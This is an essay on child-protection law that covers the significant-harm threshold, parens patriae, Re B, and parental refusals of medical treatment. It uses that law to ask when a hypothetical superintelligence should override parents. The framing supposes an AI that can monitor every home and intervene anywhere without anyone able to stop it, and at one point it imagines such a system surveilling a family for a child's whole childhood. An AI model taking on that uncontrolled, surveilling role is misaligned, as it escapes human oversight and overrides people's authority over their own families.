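# When a Superintelligence Should Override Parents: Lessons from Child-Protection Law

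## Why children are a hard case for an AI that respects people's choices

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system far more capable than any person or institution. One attractive rule is that it should leave adults free to run their own lives, even badly. The rule does not cover children, because when a parent makes a bad choice for a child, the child lives with most of the result and may be too young to object.

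Judges and social workers already overrule parents, and much of child-protection law consists of rules about when they may. Those rules suit authorities with little time, partial evidence and few good alternatives to offer a child. A superintelligence might have none of those limits, so it is unclear how many of the rules it should follow.

Suppose a superintelligence can find out what goes on in any home and intervene anywhere. It can send a nurse or a tutor, block a purchase, stop an operation or move a child to another house, and nobody can prevent it. Suppose also that it means well and has a policy of letting adults make their own choices. If a man wants to smoke, join a monastery or put his savings into a restaurant that is bound to fail, it may tell him what it expects to happen, but it won't stop him.

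Whether anyone should hand decisions to such a system is a separate dispute, which AI leaders argued over in public in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of the AI company Anthropic favoured handing over some authority. Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that the company's chief executive replied that people should never surrender their free will. The philosophers Price and Vold worry that machines better than people at ethics could leave humanity in a "well-curated moral zoo". They also point out that losing a freedom can be progress, and one of their examples is adults' freedom to put children to work in factories, which harmed the children.

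### Acting for oneself and acting for another

The classic argument for leaving adults alone comes from Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill reasoned that a person's voluntary choice is evidence that he finds the thing chosen desirable, or at least endurable, and that his good is on the whole best served by letting him pursue it in his own way. This argument works for an adult who smokes, but much less well for a father who takes his son out of school, because the father's choice is evidence of what the father wants. It may also be some evidence of what is good for the son, since most fathers know their sons and care about them, but the father can be wrong or selfish at his son's expense.

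Mill, one of the best-known defenders of individual liberty, thought a man should be free in his own concerns but not free "to do as he likes in acting for another". He thought people guarded a father's control over his children more jealously than their own freedom, as though the children were "literally, and not metaphorically, a part of himself". His main example was schooling. He wanted the state to compel every parent to educate a child up to a certain standard, with yearly public examinations and a moderate fine for the father of a child who could not read. Parents would still choose the school.

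It would be too quick to conclude that the child is simply a third party whom the superintelligence should protect as it would protect a neighbour. If a man attacks his neighbour, the superintelligence can stop him and then leave the neighbour to get on with her life. Nobody can leave a two-year-old to get on with her life. As Locke put it in *Of Paternal Power*, a chapter of his *Second Treatise of Government*, "he that understands for him, must will for him too". Someone has to decide where a small child sleeps, what she eats and which doctor she sees. If the superintelligence stands back, the parents' decision governs her. If it steps in, its own decision does. Neither is the child's free choice, so a policy of respecting free choices cannot pick between them. (A fifteen-year-old is different again, because her own wishes have begun to count.)

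The difficulty is in overriding parents, which means imposing on a child something her parents have refused. Mill separated questions about restraining people from questions about helping them, and offering a family a free tutor they can turn down restrains nobody. A superintelligence could do a great deal for children through such offers, but it would still have to decide what to do when parents refused.

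### Parental authority and parens patriae

Parental authority is the legal power of parents to decide for a child about home, schooling, religion and medical care. In *Troxel v. Granville* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court described it as a fundamental right to make decisions about the "care, custody, and control" of one's children. Locke argued that parents have this power because they have a duty to look after their offspring through the "imperfect state of childhood", and that it weakens as the child's reason grows, until it ends. On this account, the power exists for the child's sake, and a parent who abandons the duty has a weak claim to the power.

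Modern lawyers give more practical reasons for putting parents first. In *Thinking About Public Policy Toward Abuse and Neglect of Children*, the Stanford law professor Michael Wald (1980) says Americans do so because they assume children develop best with their biological parents, are committed to diversity in how people live, and doubt that state institutions can raise children well. He adds that virtually everyone would reject any other arrangement.

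The old doctrine of parens patriae, Latin for "parent of the country", limits parental authority. It holds that the sovereign may act as guardian of those who cannot protect themselves. The Supreme Court of Canada traced its history in *E. (Mrs.) v. Eve* (1986), a case about whether a court could authorise the sterilisation of a mentally disabled woman. The English Crown's care of mentally incapable adults goes back to the Middle Ages or earlier. Wardship of children began separately, as a property right under feudal landholding, and originally protected the guardian's rights rather than the child's. When feudal tenures ended in the seventeenth century, wardship should in theory have ended too, but the Court of Chancery kept it alive by treating it as a branch of parens patriae. Over time it lost its connection with property and became purely protective.

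Lord Eldon gave the doctrine its best-known justification in 1827, in a custody fight over the children of a man named Wellesley, who was notorious for his philandering and vulgar language. Eldon held that the power rested on the "obvious necessity" that the law should make someone responsible for people who cannot care for themselves. He also admitted that the court had used it only for children who had property. The court had no means of acting without property to draw on, though no rule of law limited the power to those children.

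Judges have never fixed an outer limit to the power. On Wellesley's appeal, Lord Manners thought it impossible to say what the limits were. In 1975 the English Court of Appeal lifted a judge's ban on a book about a dead man's private life, which the judge had imposed to protect the man's psychologically fragile fourteen-year-old daughter. The court lifted the ban mainly because the judge had ignored the public interest in publication, but it agreed with him that the jurisdiction had no limit in theory. One of the appeal judges, Sir John Pennycuick, added that far-reaching limits of principle must still govern its use. Eldon's courts could not reach most children, and later judges relied on self-restraint. A superintelligence could reach every child, so any limit on its power would have to come from self-restraint.

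The term parens patriae also suggests a larger comparison, in which a superintelligence becomes the parent of all humanity. Some writers recommend this, with the machine protecting a young civilisation and stepping back as it matures. Others predict a relationship more like that of owner and pet. Mills reported that Elon Musk expects humans to become "like pet Labradors". American law has extended the term in a similar way. The doctrine traditionally covered people under a legal disability, but American states came to sue as parens patriae for their citizens in general, for instance over sewage in the Mississippi, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Hawaii v. Standard Oil* (1972).

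Comparing a superintelligence's power over adults to a parent's power over children raises a separate question, as Locke's chapter shows. Locke was answering Robert Filmer, who had derived the absolute power of kings from the power of fathers. He imagined a world with one rightful monarch, who died just as his heir was born. The infant would be king of everyone and still be subject to his mother and his nurse, so a ruler's power must be different from a parent's. A parent's power rests on the child's immaturity and ends with it, so no one has that power over adults. A superintelligence that treated adults as its children would be abandoning the policy of leaving them free. The question of when to override parents keeps that policy in place and concerns children of seven or twelve.

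### Two standards and one family

Courts use two standards when they consider overruling parents. Under one, the best-interests standard, the decision-maker picks the option that is best for the child, all things considered. *Discretion, Rules, and Law* examines a typical version in the Uniform Marriage and Divorce Act, an American model statute. The Act directs courts to decide custody by the child's best interest after weighing all relevant factors, including the wishes of the parents and child, the child's important relationships, her adjustment to home, school and community, and the mental and physical health of everyone involved.

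England's test for taking a child into care is the significant-harm threshold, under which an authority may intervene only if the child is suffering, or likely to suffer, significant harm. American lawyers word the threshold differently. *Parental Rights vs. Best Interests of the Child*, a 1995 law article, describes a constitutional standard under which the state may step in only when parents are unwilling or unable to provide basic care. The article distinguishes such failures from cultural or value-based differences in how people raise children.

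In an invented example, Ana and Paul run a restaurant. Their seven-year-old daughter, Nina, does her homework in a back booth, eats well, and gets to bed at eleven. She is tired at school and slow to read. Her aunt lives two streets away in a quiet house and would gladly have her on school nights. Everyone who looks into it, including the superintelligence, agrees that it would be best for Nina to spend nights with her aunt and days with her parents. Ana and Paul refuse because they like having her with them in the evenings.

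If best interests were the only standard, the authority would send Nina to her aunt's, because she is tired and would be better off rested. Under a significant-harm threshold it is not allowed to, because her tiredness is clearly not significant harm. It can only repeat the offer.

Now the restaurant fails. Ana and Paul take night shifts in another town and leave Nina alone from six in the evening until morning, and a neighbour finds her with a burned arm from trying to cook. The threshold is plainly met, but it does not determine what should happen next. The authority could pay for a night-time carer, send Nina to her aunt on school nights, or remove her from her parents for good. It must choose among these by the best-interests standard, and the answer is probably still nights at the aunt's. The authority may now impose that arrangement. Meeting the threshold does not mean that the parents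 lose the child, and permanent removal would be a poor choice here.

Let *p* be the parents' choice, and let *V(x)* be how well the child would do under option *x*, counting any distress the intervention itself would cause. Under a best-interests test alone, the authority overrides the parents whenever some available *x* has *V(x)* greater than *V(p)*. Under a threshold test, the authority first checks whether the harm under *p* reaches a fixed level *T*, and only if it does, looks for the *x* with the highest *V*.

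The first rule is already broad when applied by a human judge, who knows a few alternatives and forecasts them badly. A superintelligence could devise thousands of alternatives and would probably find one slightly better than the parents' plan for almost every child, so under the first rule it would overrule nearly every parent about something. But the level *T* does not drop just because the authority gets better at thinking of improvements.

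Washington State once had a law that came close to the first rule for one kind of decision, who could visit a child. Anyone could petition for visits at any time, and a judge could grant them based only on the child's best interests. A couple named Troxel used the law to seek visits with their dead son's daughters, whose mother accepted some visits, but fewer than they wanted. The mother won, and according to the headnote of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Troxel v. Granville* (2000), the state may not infringe the parental right simply because a judge believes a "better" decision could be made. Only four of the nine justices joined that opinion in full, and two more concurred in the result, so it is weaker precedent than its wording suggests.

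The best-interests standard can work without a harm threshold when parents disagree with each other, as in a divorce, because somebody has to choose between them. This idea is central to *Beyond the Best Interests of the Child* (1973), an influential book by the lawyer Joseph Goldstein, the psychoanalyst Anna Freud and the psychiatrist Albert Solnit. In *The Psychological Parent-Child Relationship*, an excerpt from the book, they argue that the child's interests should be paramount "once, but not before" the child's placement becomes a matter of official controversy.

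### Reasons for restraint

The obvious drawback of a threshold is that it leaves Nina tired when everyone knows how to help her. Goldstein, Freud and Solnit thought a threshold worth having anyway, and in a sequel, *Before the Best Interests of the Child* (1979), they proposed very narrow grounds for intervention. Wald, who reviewed the sequel, also feared that coercive intervention often does more harm than good, but he found their grounds too narrow and their premises often unpersuasive. Such writers agree that there should be a threshold but disagree about how high it should be. Together with Mill, they give five reasons for having one. Whether each reason would still hold if an authority really could raise the child better is a separate question.

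- The state makes mistakes. Goldstein, Freud and Solnit called it a "fantasy" that only the most skilled and sensitive officials would apply the law, and they wanted legislators to assume that the system would operate at its worst. They also doubted anyone's ability to make long-range predictions about a child.

- Intervening itself hurts children. A child's tie to the adult who cares for her day by day matters so much, on their account, that interfering with it is extremely painful even when that adult is unfit. They went further and held that any state intrusion on the family harms the child's development, supervision at home included.

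- People disagree about good lives. An authority that overrules parents for the child's good has to use some idea of the good, and families differ about religion, ambition, discipline and much else. Mill made the point about schools, warning that a general state education would mould people "to be exactly like one another".

- Parents have interests of their own. Raising a child is a large part of many people's lives, and *Troxel* treats the power to do it as the parents' right, whatever it may also do for the child.

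- Concentrated power is dangerous. Mill thought the most cogent reason for restricting government interference was the "great evil of adding unnecessarily to its power", even where the interference takes the form of help. He expected the evil to grow as the administrative machinery became more efficient and the people running it more able.

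## England's "significant harm" test for taking a child into care

A council in England that wants to take a child into care must persuade a judge of three things in sequence. First, the child must be suffering significant harm, or be likely to, because of the care her parents give her. Second, her welfare must call for a care order. Third, the order must interfere with the family no more than necessary. If the council fails on the first point, the judge does not consider the other two, however much better off the child would be elsewhere.

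A care order gives the council parental responsibility for the child. The parents keep theirs, but the council can decide how far they may use it. The Transparency Project, a charity that explains family law to the public, thinks it more realistic to say that the council is "in the driving seat" than that responsibility is shared, as people often put it. The milder alternative, a supervision order, gives the council no parental responsibility.

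### The threshold

The first test comes from section 31 of the *Children Act 1989*. It requires that a child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm, and that the harm is attributable either to care below what one could reasonably expect of a parent or to the child's being beyond parental control.

The *Children Act 1989* defines harm as ill-treatment or the impairment of health or development, and development includes physical, intellectual, emotional and social development. Parliament later added the example of a child who sees or hears someone else being ill-treated. To decide whether an impairment is significant, the judge compares the child with "a similar child", so a girl with a learning disability doesn't count as harmed merely because she reads later than her classmates.

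The test makes no such allowance for parents. Judges are supposed to be sensitive to a family's culture and religion, but the standard is the care a reasonable parent would give, whatever the actual parents can manage. Failing to meet it does not imply blame. The white paper that preceded the Act explained that a parent "may be doing his best" and still fall short. Lord Wilson confirmed in the UK Supreme Court's *In the matter of B (a Child) (FC)* (2013), known as Re B, that the parents need not have meant any harm.

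The Act does not define "significant", so judges have to decide which harm qualifies. In Re B, Lady Hale used a dictionary definition, "considerable, noteworthy or important". She pointed out that an earlier judge's explanation, that the harm must be significant enough to justify the state in intervening, was somewhat circular. Lord Wilson thought judges should not explain the word at all, in case they ended up applying the explanation instead of the word.

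### Proving the past and predicting the future

The council has to prove its case. The judge must find that any past events it relies on more likely than not happened, a standard called the balance of probabilities. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held in an earlier case also called Re B (2008) that this standard applies however serious the accusation.

Courts cannot require proof of something that has not happened yet, so they apply a different standard to future harm. In Re H (1996) the House of Lords decided that harm is "likely" if there is a real possibility of it that "cannot sensibly be ignored" given how bad the harm would be. That possibility can be well below 50%, and the graver the harm, the smaller it can be. A one-in-twenty chance that a father will fracture his baby's skull could be enough, but near certainty that a child will become a fussy eater would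 not be.

A judge may not, however, base the prediction of harm on a suspicion. The UK Supreme Court's *In the matter of J (Children)* (2013), or Re J, tested that rule. A child called T-J had died in 2004 of non-accidental injuries. A judge later found that one parent had caused them and that the other had at least colluded in hiding the truth, but could not determine which parent had done which. T-J's mother later lived with a new partner, and they were raising three children together. The council started care proceedings for all three, relying only on the finding that the mother was a possible perpetrator.

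All seven justices ruled against the council. As Solicitors Journal's *Suspicion not enough in care proceedings* reported, Lady Hale said that a real possibility that something happened in the past cannot be the basis for a prediction about the future. The council had left out facts that might have helped it, such as the mother's part in the cover-up and her failure to protect T-J. Lord Wilson and Lord Sumption went further than the other justices, reasoning that if being on the list of suspects proves nothing by itself, it cannot add anything to other facts either.

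If the two parents were equally likely to have caused the injuries, there was a one in two chance that the woman now looking after these children had fatally injured a child. Few people would accept that risk in a babysitter, but the rule requires a court to disregard it when there is no other evidence of danger. This protects a parent who did not cause the injuries from losing her later children because of whom she once lived with. The UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* records that Lady Hale thought protecting children from violence was just as serious a matter as keeping families together, so she knew the rule might leave some children in danger. According to the New Law Journal's *Past no predictor of the future* (2013), suspicion can justify an investigation and interim steps, though not a long-term removal.

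Rules of proof help a family only if judges insist on them. In October 2025 the Court of Appeal heard a case in which a family court had ordered that it would deem the threshold met if the parents did not answer the council's allegations by a set date. The parents then missed a hearing, and the judge made care orders based on the council's draft. According to the legal blog Suesspicious Minds, the appeal judges noted failings in the draft, and also noted that the father had earlier told the court he disputed the allegations.

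### Welfare, then necessity

Once the council has crossed the threshold, the judge turns to section 1 of the Act, and the child's welfare becomes the paramount consideration. This is the best-interests standard. It comes with a checklist that includes the child's wishes, her needs, the likely effect of a change and the range of orders the judge could make instead. The judge must make no order at all unless an order would be better for the child than none, so a council can prove significant harm and still go away empty-handed. (Judges who settle disputes over medical treatment start here, with no threshold to cross.)

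The order must also be proportionate. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the family life of the child as well as her parents, and a court may interfere with it only where necessary. The most drastic interference is adoption against the parents' wishes, which permanently ends their legal relationship with the child. The European Court of Human Rights has held that it is not enough to show that the child could go to "a more beneficial environment". Lady Hale said in Re B that a court may order such an adoption only "where nothing else will do".

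She did not mean that the worse the harm, the harsher the order should be. She recalled a mother who was slowly starving her baby because she could not cope with the feeding tube. The harm was extremely serious, yet people found ways to keep the baby safe at home. In other cases the harm may be more moderate, but removal may be the only way to protect the child.

A case can therefore meet the threshold but fail the proportionality check. Suesspicious Minds' *Only just over the threshold* (2015) describes a case before Sir James Munby, then President of the Family Division, the senior family judge in England and Wales. He found that a father's violence had been "neither very frequent nor of the more serious variety", and that the council had crossed the threshold. The council wanted adoption, but Munby held that this was disproportionate.

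### Why judges put up with poor parenting

The best-known defence of the threshold comes from a case about two parents with severe learning difficulties. The council had been helping them bring up their children, aged seven and ten. According to the Law Gazette's *Care orders*, the children went into foster care after a pupil at their school alleged that the father had whipped them. A psychologist saw no obvious harm or malice, but was concerned about the "subtle and ambiguous consequences" of the parents' limitations. The first judge relied on her report to find the threshold met, but the Court of Appeal sent the case back in 2006. One of the appeal judges, who later sat in Re B as Lord Wilson, said that harm could not be significant if it was subtle and ambiguous.

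Mr Justice Hedley reheard the case in 2007 as Re L and declined to find that the threshold had been crossed. He said society must put up with parents of widely differing quality, even "the eccentric, the barely adequate and the inconsistent", and that some children would suffer disadvantage and harm as a result while others flourished. Significant harm had to be "something unusual", or at least more than ordinary human failure. Lady Hale later read him as accepting that these two children probably were suffering some harm to their intellectual development.

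Hedley started from a 1988 remark by Lord Templeman, who held that nobody is better placed to raise a child than the natural parent, however foolish or poor, unless the child is in moral or physical danger. "Public authorities cannot improve on nature," Templeman added. *Toleration of Diverse Parenting Standards* reproduces a passage in which Hedley admits that some people may find that last sentence controversial. Lady Hale was blunter in Re B. She wrote that some might disagree with Templeman if he was stating a fact, because a council that takes babies from unsatisfactory parents at birth and quickly finds them excellent adopters "can undoubtedly improve on nature". She took him to mean that public authorities have no right to do so.

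Barristers and judges have relied on Hedley's words ever since, and Hall (2020) traces their use in *Diverse parenting standards*. In *Re A (A Child)*, Sir James Munby (2015) applied them to the case of a baby boy whose mother was in prison when he was born. The father wanted to raise him, but Darlington council wanted him adopted and had many complaints about the father. He was immature and had not always been open with social workers. He sometimes drank too much and had probably smoked cannabis. At seventeen he had accepted a police caution for sex with a girl of thirteen. He had also belonged, probably briefly, to the English Defence League, an anti-Muslim protest movement. The social worker called some of this "immoral" and wrote that the boy needed positive role models, but she also wrote that she had no concern about the father's ability to meet his son's basic needs.

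Munby thought much of this extraordinary. He said that neither the council nor the court was a guardian of morality: "The justification for State intervention is harm to children, not parental immorality." He also found that nobody had connected the father's faults to any harm. The council said that the father "lacks honesty with professionals" and that the boy was therefore at risk of neglect, but it never explained how dishonesty would lead to neglect. Some of the allegations had collapsed by the end of the hearing, including one that the father had lied about being present at a fatal railway accident in his schooldays. Munby accepted that the father might not be the best of parents, but said that removing the boy permanently would be "social engineering", and sent him home to his father.

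### Amelia

Re B tested this tolerance on a child whom nobody had hurt. Lady Hale called her Amelia to protect her identity. Amelia's mother, M, was fifteen when her stepfather began having sex with her. M lived under his domination for more than twenty years and had a daughter by him. She served prison sentences for a series of frauds and for putting forward a false defence at her trial, and the judge found that her stepfather had heavily influenced all of it. She left him in 2009. Psychiatrists diagnosed somatisation disorder, a chronic condition in which a person keeps asking for tests and reporting physical symptoms that no illness adequately explains. One of them also diagnosed a mild to moderate factitious disorder, in which a person exaggerates or invents symptoms and gives false histories. Amelia's father had convictions for 52 offences and had spent about fifteen years in prison,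 but he had stayed out of trouble with the courts since 2009.

Amelia arrived eight weeks early, in April 2010. Within three weeks the council had an interim care order, and she went straight from the hospital's special baby unit to a foster mother. Her parents visited for an hour and a half, five days a week, for two years. Judge Cryan, who tried the case, found that in that time they had not "put a foot wrong" and had given her love "in spades".

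The council was mostly afraid that Amelia might copy her mother's way of being ill, or grow up confused by parents who habitually lied and fought with officials. M might also take her to doctors for unnecessary treatment, and Cryan accepted that physical harm of this sort "cannot be discounted". But the harm he feared was mainly emotional and in the future, and he thought the case had crossed the threshold "not perhaps in the most extreme way". In June 2012 he made a care order with a plan for adoption.

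The parents' hostility to professionals settled the matter. All the experts agreed that Amelia could live at home only under a programme of monitoring and support, and Cryan found that her parents would never co-operate honestly with one. M had made 23 complaints about professionals and the foster mother in twenty months. When the council told her there were cigarette butts in Amelia's laundry, she replied that the council had planted them. The father told a social worker that if Amelia died it would be on her head. The council conceded that without this obstruction a court might not have found the feared harm significant, or felt it had to order adoption.

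The UK Supreme Court upheld the order by four to one. Lord Wilson saw no reason in principle to treat emotional harm as less serious than physical harm. Lord Neuberger rejected the objection that the parents were losing their daughter because of their characters, since those characters would show in how they looked after her. He added that blocking the people who could protect a child is itself bad parenting. The majority concluded that the parents would defeat any scheme of support, so only adoption would protect Amelia.

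The outcome also depended partly on deference to Cryan, the trial judge, who had spent weeks watching these witnesses. Three of the four held that an appeal court should ask only whether the trial judge was wrong, without deciding necessity afresh. The fourth, Lord Kerr, thought an appeal court had to decide necessity for itself, but he agreed with Cryan.

Lady Hale had "the gravest doubts" about the threshold and accepted it only because of Cryan's long acquaintance with the case. She could not tell from his judgment how likely he thought the harm was. M's older daughter showed no sign of excessive medical treatment, although M's own treatment had been far heavier in those years. M had used antenatal care properly. The parents had worked well enough with people they believed were helping them, and badly with those they saw as enemies. The council had also applied to take the baby without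 first sending the usual warning letter. Lady Hale dissented on proportionality, writing that one cannot claim that nothing else will do "when nothing else has been tried". She conceded that adoption was by then almost certainly the safest solution for Amelia, but she would still have sent the case back because the question was whether adoption was necessary.

The dissent seems stronger on that question. The prediction that the parents would wreck any support programme rested heavily on how they had treated a council that was trying to take their daughter, although M's lying went back much further. The majority's reasoning is also awkward because, as Lady Hale noted, parents have no legal duty to co-operate with social services until the council has crossed the threshold, and here their lack of co-operation helped the council to cross it. An authority that treats resistance to itself as a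 danger to the child can justify a wide range of interventions.

Most of the case for removing Amelia would disappear if a superintelligence were monitoring the family. It would not need M's co-operation to learn that she had booked an unnecessary appointment, and it could tell the doctor the same day. Her parents would have kept her, but the superintelligence would have watched them for the rest of her childhood.

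### Reasons that depend on a fallible state, and reasons that don't

Hedley gave two kinds of reason for limiting state intervention. He said it was not for the state "to spare children all the consequences of defective parenting", then added, "In any event, it simply could not be done." The second reason is about capacity, which a superintelligence might well have. The words "in any event" suggest that he meant the first reason to hold even if the state had that capacity.

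Many of the judges' other reasons are also about capacity. Munby quoted a judge who feared that if courts took every child whose parents had quarrelled or drunk too much, the care system "would be overwhelmed" and adopters would run out. Lady Hale pointed out that children are often resilient, that the feared harm may never happen, and that the state can intervene later if it does. In 1992 another judge warned against weighing the known defects of real parents against "idealised perfect adopters". The rule in Re J, too, exists because courts often cannot find out who did what. These reasons would not restrain an authority that knew who had injured T-J, could foresee how Amelia would turn out and had a good home ready for every child.

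Some reasons against removal would remain even if the state could predict perfectly. Lord Wilson agreed with counsel in Re B that many parents support "vile political parties" or belong to militant religions, that their children may well take after them, and that the state could not remove the children for that reason. Munby's line about immorality is similar. Both limit the grounds on which the state may act, so a perfect prediction of a child's future opinions would still not justify removal. Lady Hale gave the clearest example. She imagined a child who would very probably grow up to be an "unhealthy couch potato" like her parents, and whom only permanent removal was sure to save from it. Even then, she wrote, removing the child would be unjustified. Her example leaves little doubt about the prediction and none about the remedy, so the objection cannot be that the state might be mistaken.

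Lord Neuberger's reason is harder to classify. He stressed that a child's interests include being brought up by her natural family. An infallible authority would have to give that interest its proper weight, but only as one part of her welfare, and a good enough alternative might outweigh it.

The reasons that would still apply to a superintelligence are the ones the judges argue for least. Lady Hale asserts that public authorities have no right to improve on nature, and the couch-potato example makes her view attractive, partly because the harm is mild. She does not explain why a family's claim to stay together should outweigh a child's claim to better health. One could reply that the judges are describing a settled tradition, and Hedley did call it one.

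Most of these remarks are also about taking children away for good, which a superintelligence would seldom need to do, because the more alternatives an authority has, the harder it is to say that nothing else will do. But section 31 governs supervision orders as well as care orders. An authority that followed it would have to find significant harm before it could impose even regular visits from a supervisor, so Nina, tired in her restaurant booth, would keep going to bed at eleven.

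## Parents who refuse treatment for a sick child

When doctors give a girl a blood transfusion against her parents' wishes, she can often go home with her parents the same week. Nobody has to find her a new family or predict how she will turn out at twenty, so most of the judges' worries about removal don't arise. The state overrides one decision, and doctors can often quantify the harm that decision would have caused. If a superintelligence overrode parents only rarely, one would expect it to begin with refusals like this.

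American judges who order treatment over parents' objections often cite *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), a child-labour case. One evening in December 1941 Sarah Prince, a Jehovah's Witness in Brockton, Massachusetts, took Betty, her nine-year-old niece and ward, out to offer religious magazines to passers-by. Betty wanted to go and believed it was her religious duty. The state convicted Prince under its child-labour laws, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction. The justices wrote that parents may be free to become martyrs themselves, but they are not free "to make martyrs of their children" before the children are old enough to choose.

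Jehovah's Witnesses also refuse blood transfusions, which they believe the Bible forbids. The line about martyrs in *Prince* fits a parent who refuses blood for a dying child much better than a girl distributing magazines, and judges soon used it that way. In 1967 a federal court in Washington State relied on *Prince* when it allowed hospitals to transfuse Witnesses' children, and the Supreme Court affirmed a year later. Courts elsewhere reach the same result. The Irish Times' *Baby given blood transfusion despite mother's objections on religious grounds* (2026) describes a High Court case in which the judge noted that the baby was "recovering well".

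Few doctors or judges now dispute that a child who could die without a blood transfusion should get one, even if the parents refuse. They disagree when the treatment is itself dangerous or unlikely to work, or when the child is old enough to refuse it too.

### Diekema's harm principle

Doctors and judges usually defend these orders as being in the child's best interests. In *Parental Refusals of Medical Treatment* (2004), the American paediatrician and ethicist Diekema rejects that defence, arguing that the phrase misdescribes what courts do and gives poor guidance to anyone who takes it literally.

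One difficulty with the best-interests standard is that both sides can appeal to it. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood for her son may believe that a transfusion would cost him his salvation, which to her is a worse loss than his life. Courts leave the theology out when they decide what is best for him. In effect they prefer the state's values to hers, and the standard does not justify that preference. Doctors can also define a child's interests too narrowly. Diekema says that when a child has leukaemia, they tend to concentrate on the extra chance of survival and underrate what the treatment will put the child through.

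Diekema also points out that nobody holds parents to this standard. College would be good for most children, yet the law doesn't make parents provide it. He admits that it is not in his own children's interests to ride in the car while he fetches coffee and a video. Parents with several children sometimes have to favour one over another. By his account, American courts generally overrule parents when a child's life is in danger and give them wide latitude when it isn't, even if the doctors would have chosen differently.

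The philosopher Loretta Kopelman, who defends the best-interests standard, had argued that it never required the literal best, only that people focus on the child and choose wisely among the alternatives. Diekema thinks this is a different standard under the old name, and he seems to be right. A superintelligence that took "best interests" literally would have to stop Diekema from driving to get his coffee. His account of what courts do fits America better than England, where judges settle treatment disputes on the child's welfare alone. Some writers think a harm threshold has no place in medicine.

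In place of best interests he proposes what he calls the harm principle, after Mill's rule that the state may use power over someone against his will only to prevent harm to others. Here the "other" is the child. Diekema would let the state consider forcing treatment on a child only when all of these conditions hold:

1. The refusal puts the child at significant risk of serious harm.
2. The harm is imminent, so someone must act immediately to prevent it.
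3. The refused treatment is necessary to prevent the harm.
4. The treatment has proven efficacy and is therefore likely to prevent the harm.
5. The treatment does not itself put the child at significant risk of serious harm, and its benefits outweigh its burdens by a clearly better margin than under the parents' choice.
6. No other option would prevent the harm while intruding less on the parents and being more acceptable to them.
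7. The state could intervene in the same way in all similar cases.
8. Most parents would agree that the intervention was reasonable.

If the harm is serious but not imminent, Diekema wants doctors to keep talking to the parents. The condition about similar cases makes the parents' reasons irrelevant. A mother who refuses a blood transfusion for her child because of her faith puts the child in the same danger as one who fears contamination, so the state should treat them alike.

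Refusals of blood transfusions and insulin easily meet these conditions. Diekema adds a case in which the harm is pain rather than death. A child with cancer is in severe pain, and his parents refuse pain medication because they fear it will kill him. The doctors should first try hypnosis or another treatment the parents will accept, but if only narcotics work, the state may insist on them.

Critics can fairly object that "significant" and "serious" are as vague as "best". Diekema concedes that any threshold needs interpretation, but replies that the main fault of "best interests" is that it makes people argue about the wrong thing. That is a good answer for a doctor deciding whether to call a judge, but it is less reassuring when applied to an authority whose interpretation nobody can check.

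In 2016 the Australian clinical ethicist Lynn Gillam introduced the term *zone of parental discretion* for the space this kind of threshold leaves to parents. It covers choices that are less than best for a child but not harmful enough to override. She designed it for hospital staff who disagree with a family. They ask whether the parents' choice would harm the child, and if it would not, they let it stand, though they can keep arguing with the parents.

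Diekema had described a similar range of acceptable options among which parents may choose. He mentions cleft lip repair as a case in which it is hard to say whether a refusal is acceptable. A child can live with a cleft lip, but it may affect her speech and how other children treat her. The zone does not settle such a case, but it puts the burden of showing harm on the person who wants to overrule the parents.

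### Two boys with cancer

Colin Newmark was three when doctors in Delaware diagnosed him with Burkitt's lymphoma, a fast-growing cancer. They proposed chemotherapy that offered less than a 40% chance of survival. His parents, Christian Scientists whose church teaches healing through prayer, refused. The state's child-protection agency asked for authority to treat him. In *Newmark v. Williams* (1991) the Delaware Supreme Court sided with the parents, calling the treatment "extremely risky, toxic and dangerously life-threatening". Colin died soon after the court announced its decision.

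In 2009, doctors gave Daniel Hauser, a thirteen-year-old from Minnesota with Hodgkin's lymphoma, about a 90% chance of survival with chemotherapy and radiation and about 5% without them. One round of chemotherapy shrank the tumour, but then his family stopped the treatment. His parents preferred the methods of a natural healing group that attributes its practices to Native Americans. A county judge found that they were medically neglecting him and ordered them to get a new X-ray and choose a cancer specialist. The X-ray showed that the tumour had grown again. Daniel's mother fled with him but returned after about a week, and he finished his treatment that autumn.

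Diekema applied his conditions to Colin himself. The table sets his assessment, with some additions, beside the same exercise for Daniel.

| Condition | Colin Newmark, 1991 | Daniel Hauser, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Significant risk of serious harm | Yes: certain death, against about 60% with treatment | Yes: about a 95% risk of death, against about 10% |
| Imminent | Yes, though there were a few days to negotiate | Yes, within weeks: the tumour was growing |
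| Necessary | Yes: no other proven treatment | Yes: no other proven treatment |
| Proven and likely to work | Proven, but more likely to fail than succeed | Yes |
| Clear net benefit | No, according to the court | Yes, despite months of unpleasant treatment |
| No milder option | None known | None known, but he could live at home |
| Same in similar cases | Yes, if the state ignored the parents' religion | Yes, on the same terms |
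| Most parents would agree | Doubtful | Very probably |

The two boys' cases differ mainly in how likely the treatment was to work and how its benefits compared with its dangers. Diekema thinks the second difference decided Colin's case. He says little about the first, but a treatment that fails six times in ten is hard to call "likely to prevent the harm", so by his own wording Colin's case may fail on that point too.

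The Delaware decision is open to criticism because chemotherapy gave Colin a 40% chance of survival and prayer gave him none, and a great many parents would choose the chemotherapy. Diekema himself allows that one could disagree with the court's calculation. The best reply is that his last condition is whether most parents would think it reasonable for the state to force a dangerous treatment on someone else's child. A parent might gladly accept the 40% chance for their own child and still doubt that other parents should have to.

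No rule sets how much a treatment must improve a child's chance of survival before parents lose the power to refuse it. Treatment was expected to raise Colin's chance by less than 40 percentage points and Daniel's by about 85. The judge in each case decides where the line falls between those figures and how far the suffering caused by treatment should move it.

### When the child refuses too

Colin was too young to have a view about chemotherapy. Daniel told the judge he would punch and kick anyone who tried to give it to him. The judge gave his objection little weight because Daniel did not believe he was ill.

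A *mature minor* is a person under the age of majority whom others judge able to make a particular decision. England's highest court accepted in the *Gillick* case of 1985 that a child under sixteen who understands enough can consent to treatment. But English judges have kept the power to overrule a minor's refusal of treatment, even at sixteen or seventeen.

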